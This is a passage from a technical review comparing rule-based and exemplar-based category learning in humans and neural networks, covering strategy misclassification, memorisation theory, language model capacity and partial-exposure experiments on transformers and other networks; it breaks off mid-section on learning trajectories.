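It is also unclear what the component measures. The researchers classified people by their answers to test items, so anyone who looked for a rule and failed to find it counted as an exemplar user. Of the 44 people they asked about this after the shape task, 17 said they had looked for a rule without success, and only three had neither looked for one nor found one. The "strategy" component may therefore partly reflect success at finding rules, though working memory does not seem to explain that success. The picture task does not require people to remember any cases, and Herzog and Goldwater conclude that memorising is not essential to what they call an exemplar strategy.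 Attention to surface features may be enough. They also cannot rule out that people kept using their approach from the first task.

### Mistaking one strategy for another

Many studies identify a person's strategy by fitting a few models to their answers and choosing the one that fits best. Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, examined how much the result depends on the method. Their 62 students sorted lines that varied in length and orientation into four categories over 400 training trials. The best strategy was to weigh the two features against each other, which psychologists call information integration. Information-integration strategies include comparing an item with a category's prototype, so even correctly giving someone's strategy this label would not show that they used exemplars.

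A person could do nearly as well with separate rules for each feature. They could assign very short lines to one category, very long ones to another, and very steep and very shallow ones to the remaining two. Only a few training lines would be ambiguous under these rules, so it is hard to tell from training data whether a person follows them or integrates the features.

Donkin and colleagues therefore added 125 new lines, shown without corrective feedback, in regions where the strategies lead to different answers. They fitted 27 models, whereas many earlier studies had used one information-integration model and two kinds of rule model. They also took account of how strongly the data favoured one model over the others.

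The standard method labelled 89% of the students (about 55 people) as using information integration. The stricter analysis identified only 48% (about 30) as clearly doing so. The other 52% included people whose answers did not clearly favour either kind of strategy, so they were not all necessarily rule users. The stricter figure also depends on which 27 models were compared, and someone whose real strategy was not among them could still be misclassified.

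Such errors can affect conclusions about whole groups of people. Schnyer and colleagues (2009) used the standard kind of analysis to compare patients with prefrontal cortex damage to healthy people. They concluded that the healthy group did better because more of its members had adopted the best strategy. This explanation is less secure if the analysis assigns people to that strategy too readily. Misclassification can also create apparent evidence for two separate learning systems. Edmunds and colleagues used simulations to re-examine a result that seemed to support separate verbal and implicit systems, and found that, because strategies can be misidentified, a single process could also explain the result.

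## Theory of when a learner stores cases

In the generalised context model, the sensitivity c represents how well a learner tells items apart. Suppose a new item lies at distance 1 from one stored case of category B and at distance 2 from three stored cases of category A. By the model's formula, the probability of answering B is

P(B) = e^(−c) / (e^(−c) + 3e^(−2c)) = 1 / (1 + 3e^(−c))

With c = 0.5 this is about 35%, and the three more distant cases usually determine the decision. With c = 3 it is about 87%, and the nearest case usually does. The two sides are equal at c = ln 3, or about 1.1. More generally, if m competing cases are each further away than the nearest case by Δ, the nearest case outweighs them combined when c × Δ is greater than ln m. With 20 competitors and a Δ of 1, c must be more than about 3.

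This learner has no rule and always compares the new item with the same four stored cases in the same way. Yet if a rule would put the item in A, the change in the learner's answers looks like the one that Rouder and Ratcliff describe in *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*. The answers agree with the rule when items are confusable and with the nearest remembered case when items are distinct.

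As in the bar experiments, a high value of the scaling parameter γ can make the learner's answers look like those of someone following a rule. With c = 0.5 and γ = 10, the learner answers A more than 99% of the time. Removing two of the three A cases would show that the learner relies on stored cases, because it would then answer B 99% of the time. Someone following a rule would not change their answer, provided that the remaining cases still supported the rule.

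A learner can store a case and still misclassify it, so a wrong answer on a training item doesn't show that the learner failed to store it. For example, if the three A cases are at distance 1 from the stored B case, then at c = 0.5 the learner labels the B case as B only 35% of the time.

Sensitivity may depend on experience as well as on the items. *Exemplar-based judgment or direct recall* discusses a closely related parameter, s, the similarity that remains when two items differ on one feature. One interpretation is that s measures how poorly the learner discriminates between cases in memory. Well-learned cases leave more distinct traces, so practice lowers s, which has the same effect as raising c.

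### Why accurate learning can require memorising rare cases

The context model assumes that people store every case, whether or not it is useful. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) asks when storing a case improves accuracy on new items. The question arose because neural networks often fit 95% to 100% of their training labels but get only 50% to 80% of test items right. They must therefore have fitted many labels that they could not have predicted from the other cases. Feldman argues that the best possible learner may have to fit such labels, although researchers had traditionally regarded doing so as a fault.

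In this argument, each category is a mixture of many kinds of item. Pictures of birds, for example, show different species, from different angles and in different surroundings. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a "long tail". In a training set of n cases, many kinds appear only once. If such a kind makes up about 1/n of all items, its single example, which Feldman calls atypical, will probably be useful later. If the kind is much rarer, the example is an outlier and will almost never be useful. The learner cannot tell the two apart because it has seen only one example of each kind.

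In one of Feldman's distributions, half of all items come from 500 kinds that each have a frequency of one in a thousand, and the other half come from 500,000 kinds that each have a frequency of one in a million. In a training set of 1,000 cases, about 184 of the more common kinds and about 500 of the rarer ones will appear exactly once. A learner that remembers all 684 labels is prepared for about 18% of future items, almost entirely because of the 184 more common kinds. But it can get the full benefit only by storing the 500 nearly useless cases too.

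Feldman turns this into a lower bound on a learner's error:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. If p is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, and E stands for an average over kinds, then

τ₁ = E[p²(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)]

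In the example above, τ₁ is about 0.27/n. For a more realistic case, Feldman uses 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training cases, with the frequency of the i-th most common kind proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training cases are then the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common categories, a learner that does not fit these single cases has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best learner's, which is about 15%. If no kinds have a frequency near 1/n, ignoring single cases adds almost no errors, however many of them there are.

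The argument applies only to labels that the learner cannot infer from the rest of the data. If the learner has discovered that colour alone determines whether something is a dax, it does not need to memorise one more green object. Fitting a lone case is worthwhile when its label is probably right, even though some such labels will be wrong. But if a mislabelled case has many correctly labelled neighbours, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one may do harm.

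Fitting a training case also helps only if it affects the answers to other items. When items have many features, hardly any new item exactly matches an old one, so a learner could get all its training items wrong without affecting its accuracy on new ones. Feldman therefore adds a condition called subpopulation coupling, under which the learner's answer to a stored case tends to carry over to other items of the same kind. A learner that copies the label of the nearest stored case meets this condition perfectly if every item is closer to all items of its own kind than to any item of another kind. Feldman also proves that some linear classifiers meet it when different kinds have little in common, and expects that deep neural networks often do.

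In this theory, rarity makes a case worth storing, and distinctness from other kinds lets the stored case influence the right new items. The linear classifiers also show that a learner can generalise this way without keeping any past cases.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes the theory's relevance to more typical datasets as unclear. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, points out that learners probably memorise all the cases in the tail, although only some of them help with any test item. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, extend the theory by arguing that memorisation can help a learner combine rare features. If they are right, an answer may depend on a stored case that only partly resembles the new item.

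### Learning a rule and unrelated facts together

A learner of English has to pick up the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses when one learner can do both.

The training set consists of n points, each with d randomly drawn features. A hidden rule divides the space with a flat boundary and assigns the label +1 to one side and −1 to the other. A fraction 1 − ε of the training points get their labels from this rule. The rest are "facts", whose labels come from a coin toss. The training data does not mark which points are facts. The ratio α = n/d is the number of training points per feature.

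Farné and colleagues measure the learner's generalisation error, which is how often it breaks the rule on new points, and its memorisation error, which is how often it gets the facts wrong when it sees them again. A learner that knew the rule perfectly and nothing else would have a memorisation error of 50%, because half of the coin tosses agree with the rule by chance.

A linear learner, which can only draw a flat boundary, cannot both learn the rule well and remember the facts well in the cases that Farné and colleagues plot. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes it less likely to fit individual labels. Some regularisation helps it learn the rule, but it then remembers fewer facts.

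Kernel regression is more flexible. It adds up the new item's similarities to all the training cases, after multiplying each by a weight learned in training. This resembles the sum in the context model, except that the weights can be negative. When d is large, only two properties of the similarity function affect the errors. One, μ₁², is how quickly similarity rises as two unrelated points become slightly more alike, and it helps with learning the rule. The other, μ⋆², is how much more similar a point is to itself than this initial rise would predict, and it provides room for facts. If the learner minimises squared errors, it can remember every fact and also learn the rule as well as this method allows when

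μ⋆² / μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

If the ratio is lower, the learner needs regularisation to learn the rule that well, so it forgets some facts. If the ratio is higher, the learner can remember all the facts but learns the rule less well.

This condition does not include the amount of data, α, so adding data does not change the best balance, though it does reduce the generalisation error. When data are already plentiful, quadrupling them halves the error, whereas an ideal learner of the rule would cut it to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can improve that fast and still remember the facts.

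One of their similarity functions is close to that of the context model. It is exp(−η(1 − ρ)), where ρ is 1 for identical points and about 0 for unrelated ones, and η has much the same role as the sensitivity c. Putting this function into the condition above gives the best value of η for each share of facts:

| Share of facts in training (ε) | Best sensitivity (η) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 1.21 |
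| 20% | 1.59 |
| 50% | 2.98 |

The learner should distinguish more sharply between items when the data contain more arbitrary labels. How distinct the items are cannot explain this, because facts and rule-following points come from the same random distribution, so facts are as easy to tell apart from one another as rule-following points are.

This learner also shows that storing cases is different from deciding by them, since it can remember all its facts and still classify new points mainly by the rule. In a space with very many features, a new random point is almost equally unlike every stored one, so no single fact has much influence on how the learner classifies it.

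Farné and colleagues also tried the task with photographs. Networks had to learn a rule, telling cats from dogs, and memorise facts, which were random labels for cars. The 6,144 training pictures included 1,228 cars. After training each network, the researchers froze its internal representation (the numbers into which it converts a picture) and refitted only the final linear step with different amounts of regularisation. The version that was best at telling cats from dogs forgot a substantial fraction of the cars when the representation was untrained, but remembered every car when the representation had been learned by a four-layer network.

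Networks that learn their own features can therefore largely escape the trade-off, although the researchers do not claim that the number of layers alone explains this. The photographs also differ from the theory because cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so the network could have kept the facts apart by their appearance. Randomly labelling some of the cats and dogs would have been a harder test.

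### How much a language model can store

A model's size also limits how much it can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit by training small language models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. The strings had no pattern, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many bits each model's predictions would save when used to compress the strings.

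The total stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a number that training adjusts). A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 complete strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier used a different method and estimated about 2 bits per parameter. The newer figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

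With real text, a model can also learn general patterns. The models memorised training sets that were small enough to fit within their capacity. Their predictions of new text got worse as the amount of data approached capacity, then improved quickly once it exceeded capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each case separately has to share information between cases, which leads it to generalise. If so, changing only the size of the model or the amount of data could change how much the model memorises the same items.

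Large language models are far beyond this point. The researchers give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or around one two-thousandth of the text. It therefore cannot have memorised most of its training data word for word, but we can't tell from this ratio which passages it did memorise.

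A learner with limited capacity also has less reason to store every rare example. In the distribution with 1,000 training cases, only 27% of the kinds seen once are common enough to be worth remembering, compared with more than 99% of the kinds seen twice. If every case takes the same space, the learner should store the repeated kinds first.

### What distinctness could mean in a network

To test Rouder and Ratcliff's claim on a network, researchers have to decide what makes an item distinct for it. One candidate is distance in the network's internal representation, another is rarity in the training data, and a third is the number of times the network saw the item. The three can disagree about the same picture, as in an imaginary training set of skin photographs:

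| Training picture | Far from other pictures? | Rare kind? | Repeated often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only picture of a rare rash that looks like no other | yes | yes | no |
| The only picture of a rare rash that looks much like eczema | no | yes | no |
| An ordinary picture of eczema, copied 1,000 times | no | no | yes |

Suppose the network then sees a new picture of the rash in the second row. If distance determines a stored case's influence, the many eczema pictures should outweigh the single correct one. If rarity determines it, that one picture should have a strong influence, because nothing else in the training data could supply the right answer. If the new picture instead resembles the copied one, the copied picture should matter much only if repetition determines influence.

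Distance is the closest match to what Rouder and Ratcliff mean, since items that lie close together are easy to confuse. It must be distance for the network, which may differ from distance for people. Feldman notes that a learner divides its data into kinds that depend on its own representation and need not match human categories. The measurement can also become circular, because a network may place a case far from the others as a result of memorising it. The distance then cannot explain why the case was memorised.

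Repeating a case can compensate for it being only slightly closer to the item than competing cases. In the earlier example with c = 3, one B case is near the item and three A cases are further away. If the A cases are only 0.1 further away than the B case, instead of 1, the probability of answering B falls from 87% to 31%. Storing ten copies of the B case raises it to 82%, assuming that each copy counts separately. The effect would be larger if repetition also makes the memory more distinct, as *Exemplar-based judgment or direct recall* suggests.

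Rarity instead makes an answer depend on one particular case, which is not the same as making the decision exemplar-based. Suppose the learner has ten different B cases at distance 1 and, as before, three A cases at distance 2. It answers B about 98% of the time, and removing one of the ten makes almost no difference, even though the decision is still entirely exemplar-based. Researchers who removed single cases would therefore find strong effects for rare kinds of case and weak effects for common kinds, even if the network processed them all in the same way. They should instead remove all the cases near a test item together.

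These differences suggest how to state the human-derived prediction so that it could be proved wrong. Researchers could take the experiment that would settle the question for people and run it on networks. It compares two versions of a task that differ only in how easily the training cases are confused. Repetition and rarity would be the same in both versions, and each new item would match its closest training case equally well. To measure how easily the cases are confused, the researchers could train a separate network to identify individual cases and count its mistakes.

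If Rouder and Ratcliff's finding carries over to networks, accuracy should differ more between agreeing and conflicting items when the training cases are distinct than when they are confusable. With distinct cases, removing those near a conflicting item should also make the network follow the rule more often. With confusable cases, the network should follow the rule on both kinds of item, even after researchers remove some of the more distant cases that support the rule's answer, as long as enough remain to establish the rule. Without this last check, an exemplar learner with low sensitivity could be mistaken for a rule user.

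The prediction fails if the difference in accuracy is the same in both versions, or larger when the cases are confusable. It partly fails if the network relies on nearby cases when items are distinct but does not follow a rule when they are confusable. That outcome would support only the weaker claim that fits the experiments on people.

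## Experiments on networks taught artificial categories

Researchers who train a small network on invented categories know every case it learned from and the rule behind the labels. The partial exposure test, which Dasgupta and colleagues devised for the daxes and feps described earlier, relies on this knowledge. Colour again determines the name, and the test object is the green circle, which the network did not see in training.

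### The partial exposure test

The researchers train the same kind of learner on three different sets of objects and ask each resulting copy to name the green circle.

| Training condition | Objects in training | Rule learner | Exemplar learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamonds (dax), purple circles (fep) | dax or fep, depending on the feature it chose | undecided |
| No exposure | green diamonds (dax), purple diamonds (fep) | dax | dax |
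| Partial exposure | green diamonds (dax), purple diamonds (fep), purple circles (fep) | dax | undecided |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner uses more readily. In the no-exposure condition, which Dasgupta and colleagues call "zero shot", training includes no circles. The partial-exposure condition adds purple circles, which fit the colour rule but make an exemplar learner more likely to answer "fep".

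Two scores summarise the results:

feature bias = accuracy under cue conflict − 0.5

EvR = accuracy with no exposure − accuracy with partial exposure

Accuracy is the share of test objects that the learner names according to the rule. An EvR of zero indicates rule use. A learner might fail on green circles simply because it cannot handle any new shape, so the no-exposure condition serves as the baseline.

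Dasgupta and colleagues keep the two categories equal in size. Under partial exposure, half of the training objects are therefore green diamonds, and each kind of purple object makes up a quarter. This gives an exemplar learner a slight preference for "dax". Applying the generalised context model to these proportions, with equal attention to both features and γ at 1, gives the following chances of answering "dax":

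| Sensitivity c | No exposure | Partial exposure | EvR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 55% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 73% | 59% | 0.14 |
| 6 | 95% | 66% | 0.30 |

This learner's score cannot exceed 0.33, however high c is, unless it attends more to shape than to colour. A score near zero does not prove rule use either, because this learner decides entirely by stored cases and still answers "dax" more than 99% of the time in both conditions when c = 6 and γ = 10.

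### Learners of known type

Dasgupta and colleagues checked the score on learners whose workings they understood. The items were points on a plane, grouped into four round clouds, one for each combination of two features. The features were equally easy to learn.

A linear classifier, with its straight boundary, had an EvR of zero. The score rose clearly above zero when the researchers added the product of the two features as an input, which allowed the classifier to treat one combination as a special case. A penalty on large weights lowered the score, and a penalty that drives unneeded weights to exactly zero returned it to zero.

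Gaussian processes, which classify a new point by its similarity to the training points, were at the other extreme. Their length scale sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, so a short length scale has the same effect as a high c. Their score rose as the length scale shrank, as in the table above. Simple neural networks scored in between. Their score jumped when the researchers increased the number of hidden units from 2 to 16, but arranging 16 units in four layers instead of one did not raise it further.

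The score therefore ranks these learners in the expected order. But a Gaussian process with a long length scale still compares each new point with all the stored ones, so its score is low because its sensitivity is low, not because it lacks stored cases.

### Film reviews and faces

The researchers next used real text. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one word at a time, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film", which is about equally common in both kinds.

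The network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly with no exposure to the word "film", but only 30.1% with partial exposure. The difference gives an EvR of 0.54. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the word was misleading the network. Accuracy under cue conflict was 19.7%, which shows that the word was much easier for the network to learn than the sentiment. This feature bias probably accounts for some of the large EvR, because an exemplar learner that attended equally to both features could not have had an EvR above 0.33.

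The experiments on photographs of faces deal with this problem better. Dasgupta and colleagues trained image classifiers of many sizes on six pairs of attributes, such as whether a person was male and whether their mouth was open. EvR depended on how easy the two attributes were to learn, but a line fitted to the results put EvR above zero even with no feature bias. Network size made no consistent difference.

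Blond men are rare in this collection of photographs. The researchers trained one small network with and without a related group of images, then tested it on the photographs of blond men.

| Attribute to recognise | Group left out | Accuracy with the group | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | blond women | 60.2% | 75.1% |
| Blond | men who are not blond | 49.8% | 68.2% |

Leaving some correctly labelled images out of the training data improved the network's accuracy by 15 to 18 percentage points. A rule learner would have gained nothing, because those images fit the same rule as the rest. Training a network on more combinations of features can therefore make it worse on the combinations that are still missing.

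### Correlation and shortcuts

Partial exposure also creates a correlation between the two features. All the daxes in training are diamonds, while half of the feps are circles, so shape partly predicts the name, with a correlation of 0.58. A network that learns to use any feature correlated with the label would do worse for that reason alone.

To test this explanation, Dasgupta and colleagues built other training sets with the same correlation. In the version with faces, the proportions were equivalent to 82.5% of feps and 25% of daxes being circles. Accuracy on the test combination was close to its level with no exposure. In the experiment with points on a plane, sets where 1% or 10% of the daxes were circles also gave much higher accuracy than partial exposure. The strength of the correlation alone therefore cannot explain the result.

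In this control, however, any dax that is a circle is a green circle, so all of the training sets contain the combination being tested. An exemplar learner would also improve, because it would have stored some green circles. The control shows that the mix of combinations matters, but not that networks handle the missing combination by comparing it with stored cases.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, describe another way to fail the test. Shape alone gives the right name for two of the three kinds of training object, and a learner can memorise the third. It would then have the rule "diamonds are daxes and circles are feps" with an exception for purple diamonds, much like a person in the RULEX model. It would call the green circle a fep. A high EvR can therefore come from a wrong rule with a memorised exception. One would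 expect accuracy well below 50%, as in the film reviews, from such a learner.

### Learning from training and learning from a prompt

The networks described so far stored what they learned in their parameters, or weights. A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of learning in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

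Each artificial item was a list of 64 numbers. The first 32 represented one feature and the other 32 represented a second. Each value of a feature had a fixed pattern of numbers, with a little random variation added. In one experiment, a 12-layer transformer learned three of the four combinations of values through ordinary training, and the researchers then tested it on the fourth. It gave the rule's answer every time, in all ten training runs.

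In the other experiment, the three combinations appeared only in the prompt. The researchers first trained the network on sequences with randomly assigned labels, so that it had to look up each answer in the prompt. On the partial exposure test, it split its answers equally between the labels of two items, one that shared the relevant feature with the test item and one that shared the irrelevant feature. The network could also have chosen a third label in the prompt, so it was not guessing at random.

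The experiments usually showed one of the training combinations twice as often as the others, to balance the labels. As calculated above, this repetition biases an exemplar learner toward the rule's answer. But Chan and colleagues found the same pattern without the repetition, when an exemplar learner should, if anything, have been biased toward the other answer. This makes the result for learning in the weights considerably stronger.

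The preliminary training may partly explain why the network used the prompt in an exemplar-based way. The final item in those sequences always belonged to a class already shown in the prompt, so the network could find the match and copy its label. Chan and colleagues regard this training as neutral because a rule would also have worked, but it gave the network no reason to ignore a feature. When they trained a network on sequences that required a rule, it used a rule on new sequences too.

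They then gave a similar test to language models already trained on large amounts of web text. A prompt contained statements such as "a red triangle is hib" and "a blue square is fep", repeated six times in mixed order, and the model had to name a blue triangle. In this baseline, a cue-conflict prompt, colour and shape predicted the name equally well, and the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, tended to go by colour.

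Adding "a red square is hib" makes colour the only feature that predicts the name. The 70-billion-parameter model then went by colour more often than in the baseline, and by shape more often when the added statement made shape predictive instead. The model cannot simply have preferred the more frequent label, because in both example prompts the rule gives the rarer one. But it did not follow the rule every time, so Chan and colleagues call it partly rule-based. The effect was weaker in a 7-billion-parameter model and almost absent in a 1-billion-parameter model.

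Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains many rule-like patterns, which only larger models pick up. In their artificial experiments, networks with more layers or other added capacity did not use the prompt in a more rule-based way, so size alone does not seem to be enough. They did not test how the language models generalise from their weights, which would have required control over the training data.

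### Why the two papers disagree about weights

Dasgupta and colleagues describe ordinary neural networks as exemplar-based, while Chan and colleagues found that transformers were completely rule-based when they learned by changing their weights. The experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Dasgupta and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | simple feedforward networks, an LSTM, image classifiers | transformers |
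| Items | points on a plane, film reviews, faces | lists of 64 numbers |
| Features equally easy to learn? | only for the points | yes |
| Result of learning in the weights | intermediate for the points, exemplar-based for reviews and faces | rule-based |

Unequal features can explain part of the gap, especially for the film reviews, but not all of it, because the simple networks had an EvR above zero even for the points on a plane.

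A network's architecture may also affect whether it learns a rule or memorizes cases. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to classify strings of zeros and ones according to rules. In the simplest task, one position determined the label and up to several hundred others were irrelevant. Transformers classified almost all new strings correctly, even when the researchers had flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels. On the longer strings, LSTMs fitted their training data perfectly but classified fewer than 75% of new strings correctly.

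Bhattamishra and colleagues also measured how often a trained network's answer changes when one input changes. Transformers were consistently less sensitive than LSTMs on the artificial strings but not on two collections of real reviews. One of those was the film-review collection that Dasgupta and colleagues used, so a transformer might not have done much better than their LSTM on the word "film".

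Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, offer a more general account of what networks do with missing combinations. It applies neatly to the partial exposure test, although they do not discuss that test. Let x be +1 for green and −1 for purple, let z be +1 for a circle and −1 for a diamond, and let positive outputs mean "dax". Every function that fits the three training objects has the form

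f(x, z) = x + a(1 + x)(1 + z)

for some number a, because the second term is zero for every object except the green circle. For the green circle the output is 1 + 4a. A value of a = 0 gives the colour rule, a = −1/4 leaves the learner undecided, and a = −1/2 gives "fep".

Any value other than zero introduces the product xz, which makes the function more complex. Abbe and colleagues measure complexity by how many features a function multiplies together, and call this its degree. They trained networks on data with some combinations missing and examined which of the possible functions each network learned. Transformers that could attend to the whole input at once learned functions very close to the one of lowest degree. Other multilayer networks also tended toward low-degree functions, but less strongly. If this result carries over to the partial exposure test, transformers should pass it and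 simple networks should fall somewhere in between, as the two papers found.

The number of inputs may matter too. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of their result for a simplified type of network, but that version becomes exact only as the number of inputs grows very large. Each point on Dasgupta and colleagues' plane had two inputs, while each of Chan and colleagues' items had 64.

Preferring the simplest function gives the right answer only when the true rule is the simplest. In one of Abbe and colleagues' tasks, the correct output was the product of two features, and the combination −1, −1 was missing from the training data. The transformer learned approximately the sum of the features minus 1, which fits the other three combinations but gives −3 for the missing one, where the correct output is 1.

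Networks don't always learn the lowest-degree function that fits their training data. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, show that they can learn a different one when features have more than two values and the data represent them as plain integers. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), a transformer learned to check whether a string consisted entirely of ones. In training, zeros appeared only among the first 15 positions. The lowest-degree function would ignore the other positions, but the transformer detected zeros there too, with 100% accuracy.

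Architecture therefore seems likely to explain much of the disagreement, and the choice of features some of the rest. Neither team trained the other's type of network on its own data. Training a transformer on the film reviews and an LSTM on the 64-number items would separate the two explanations.

### Newer models

Chan and colleagues' finding about size is based on three language models from 2022 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of their test on newer ones. In a related study, *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people extended a made-up verb to new sentence forms even when they associated no meaning with it, while the language models did so only when they could draw an analogy based on meaning. This fits the idea that the models rely on similarity where people can use an abstract pattern, but the experiment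 did not test whether particular stored cases influenced the answers.

*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) fits the generalised context model to the category choices of people and of a trained model. It compares the generalised context model with a prototype model but not with a rule, so it cannot show whether a rule or remembered cases drive those choices. *LECAT* (2026) studies memorisation and generalisation in the categories that language models learn from their pretraining data, which Chan and colleagues left out. Researchers still test new kinds of transformer on tasks with missing combinations, including the product task above, as in *Making Transformers Logical* (2026).

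### Transformers small enough to test completely

In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) trained transformers with only about 6,000 to 10,000 parameters. Each item had one object on the left and one on the right, and each object had one of four colours and one of four shapes. This gives 256 possible items, so Ootani could test every network on every possible question.

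The networks learned to answer questions about the colour of the left object, the colour of the right object and the shape of the left object. Ootani then tested them on the shape of the right object. He supplied the information in five formats, including words, a separate code for each feature, and codes that blended the features. Every format contained enough information for a perfect score. The networks learned the three trained questions well but scored only 15% to 23% on the new one, below the 25% expected from guessing. Making the networks up to 25 times larger did not improve that score.

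This doesn't necessarily contradict Chan and colleagues' result, because the task is different. A learner can solve the partial exposure test by ignoring a feature, but here it needs both the position and the attribute. During training, every question about shape concerned the left object, so "for shape, look left" fits the data perfectly. Many of the networks came close to doing this. When the features had separate codes and the two shapes differed, the networks gave the left object's shape 71% to 87% of the time. Changing the left shape usually changed their answer, while changing the right one had almost no effect.

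Ootani describes the networks as memorising, and notes that nothing in their training penalised memorisation. But the networks could equally have made these errors by following a simple general pattern that happened to be wrong, so the errors do not show that they compared new questions with particular stored cases.

The paper also records explanations that failed. Ootani initially expected blended codes to help because the network would have to work out the separate features itself, but the most heavily blended code did worst. Ootani has also withdrawn a claim, made in the first version of the paper, that networks learned the missing question from fewer examples when all the features shared one input pathway. The pathways could all compute the same functions, and the apparent advantage came from the strength of the signal that each one added to the network at the start of training. The advantage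 disappeared when the information had its own place in the input sequence.

Ootani also withdrew a claim that some networks briefly answered the new question correctly early in training. The original figure of 36% averaged each network's best score, which favors chance fluctuations. The average score across networks never rose reliably above chance.

### How close these experiments come to varying distinctness

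None of these experiments varied how easily a network could confuse its training cases while keeping everything else the same. Dasgupta and colleagues kept the clouds of points equally far apart. They varied the length scale of the Gaussian processes, but this changes the learner's sensitivity, not the items. Chan and colleagues kept the random variation in their items fixed.

Lippl and Stachenfeld come closer. They derived how firmly one kind of similarity-based classifier should give the rule's answer to the missing combination. Let S be the similarity between two items that share one of their two features, on a scale where identical items score 1 and items with nothing in common score 0. If 1 means as firmly as for a training item, then

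firmness with no exposure = S / (1 − S)

firmness with partial exposure = 2S² / (1 − 2S²)

| Similarity S | No exposure | Partial exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The classifier's preference for the rule's answer weakens as items that share a feature become easier to tell apart, and it weakens faster under partial exposure. This is the direction expected from the human finding. But the preference never reverses, so EvR would stay at zero unless the items also varied randomly. The classifier also works the same way throughout, as in the earlier examples where only sensitivity changed.

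Lippl and Stachenfeld tested related predictions on image networks. Each image combined two pictures, such as handwritten digits, and each picture's category had a hidden value between −4 and 4. They trained the networks to give the sum of the two values for some pairs of categories, then tested them on new pairs. If a network learns something specific to each training pair as well as the two separate values, its answers for new pairs should be too close to zero. For example, with S = 0.4 and training only on pairs in which at least one value is zero, the theory predicts an answer of 4 where the correct sum is 6.

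The networks' answers did shrink in this way. Placing the digits closer together lowered S inside the network, so pairs with a digit in common became easier to tell apart, and the answers shrank further. Greater task difficulty alone does not explain this, since performance on new images of familiar pairs did not consistently change. Spacing had a much smaller effect in vision transformers. When the cases were made more distinct for a network, it relied more on what was specific to each training case. But the task was addition, with no nearby case to compete with a rule, and the spacing may have changed other things.

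Ootani varied how easily a simple classifier could read the separate features from the input. Ootani also trained the networks on a small share of the questions about the right object's shape and tested them on the rest.

| Features readable from the input | Accuracy with 10% of the new questions in training | Accuracy with 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57% | 93% |
| 82% | 48% | 67% |
| 76% | 47% | 57% |
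| 53% | 32% | 34% |

Networks generalised worse when the features were harder to read. Even if hard-to-read items count as confusable, this does not necessarily contradict the human finding, which suggests that confusable items should encourage a rule. A network cannot apply a rule about a feature it cannot extract, and low accuracy does not show that it was using stored cases instead. A fair test would keep the relevant feature equally easy to read and change only how much the cases differ in their other features.

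## Experiments that follow networks through training

Johansen and Palmeri's participants generalised from a single feature early in training and from several features later. Researchers can look for a similar change in a network by saving copies of it during training and testing each one. Knowledge of particular training cases is hard to separate from knowledge of the general pattern, since both improve the network's answers to the training cases.

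### Measuring case knowledge in bits

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) used an artificial language that let them calculate how useful the general pattern is. The language has 60 words, ten in each of six categories (A, B, C, D, E and U). A grammatical string contains one word from each of A to E, in that order, and a U word at either the beginning or the end.

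The researchers trained the networks on 50,000 of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations and kept 5,000 others for testing. Combining each training combination with every U word in both positions gave 1,000,000 training strings. The networks saw every word in training, so only the combinations in the test strings were new.

If a network gives a string probability p, the string costs it −log₂(p) bits, so a lower cost means a better prediction. A network that knows nothing treats all 60 words as equally likely at each of the six positions:

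6 · log₂(60) = 35.44 bits

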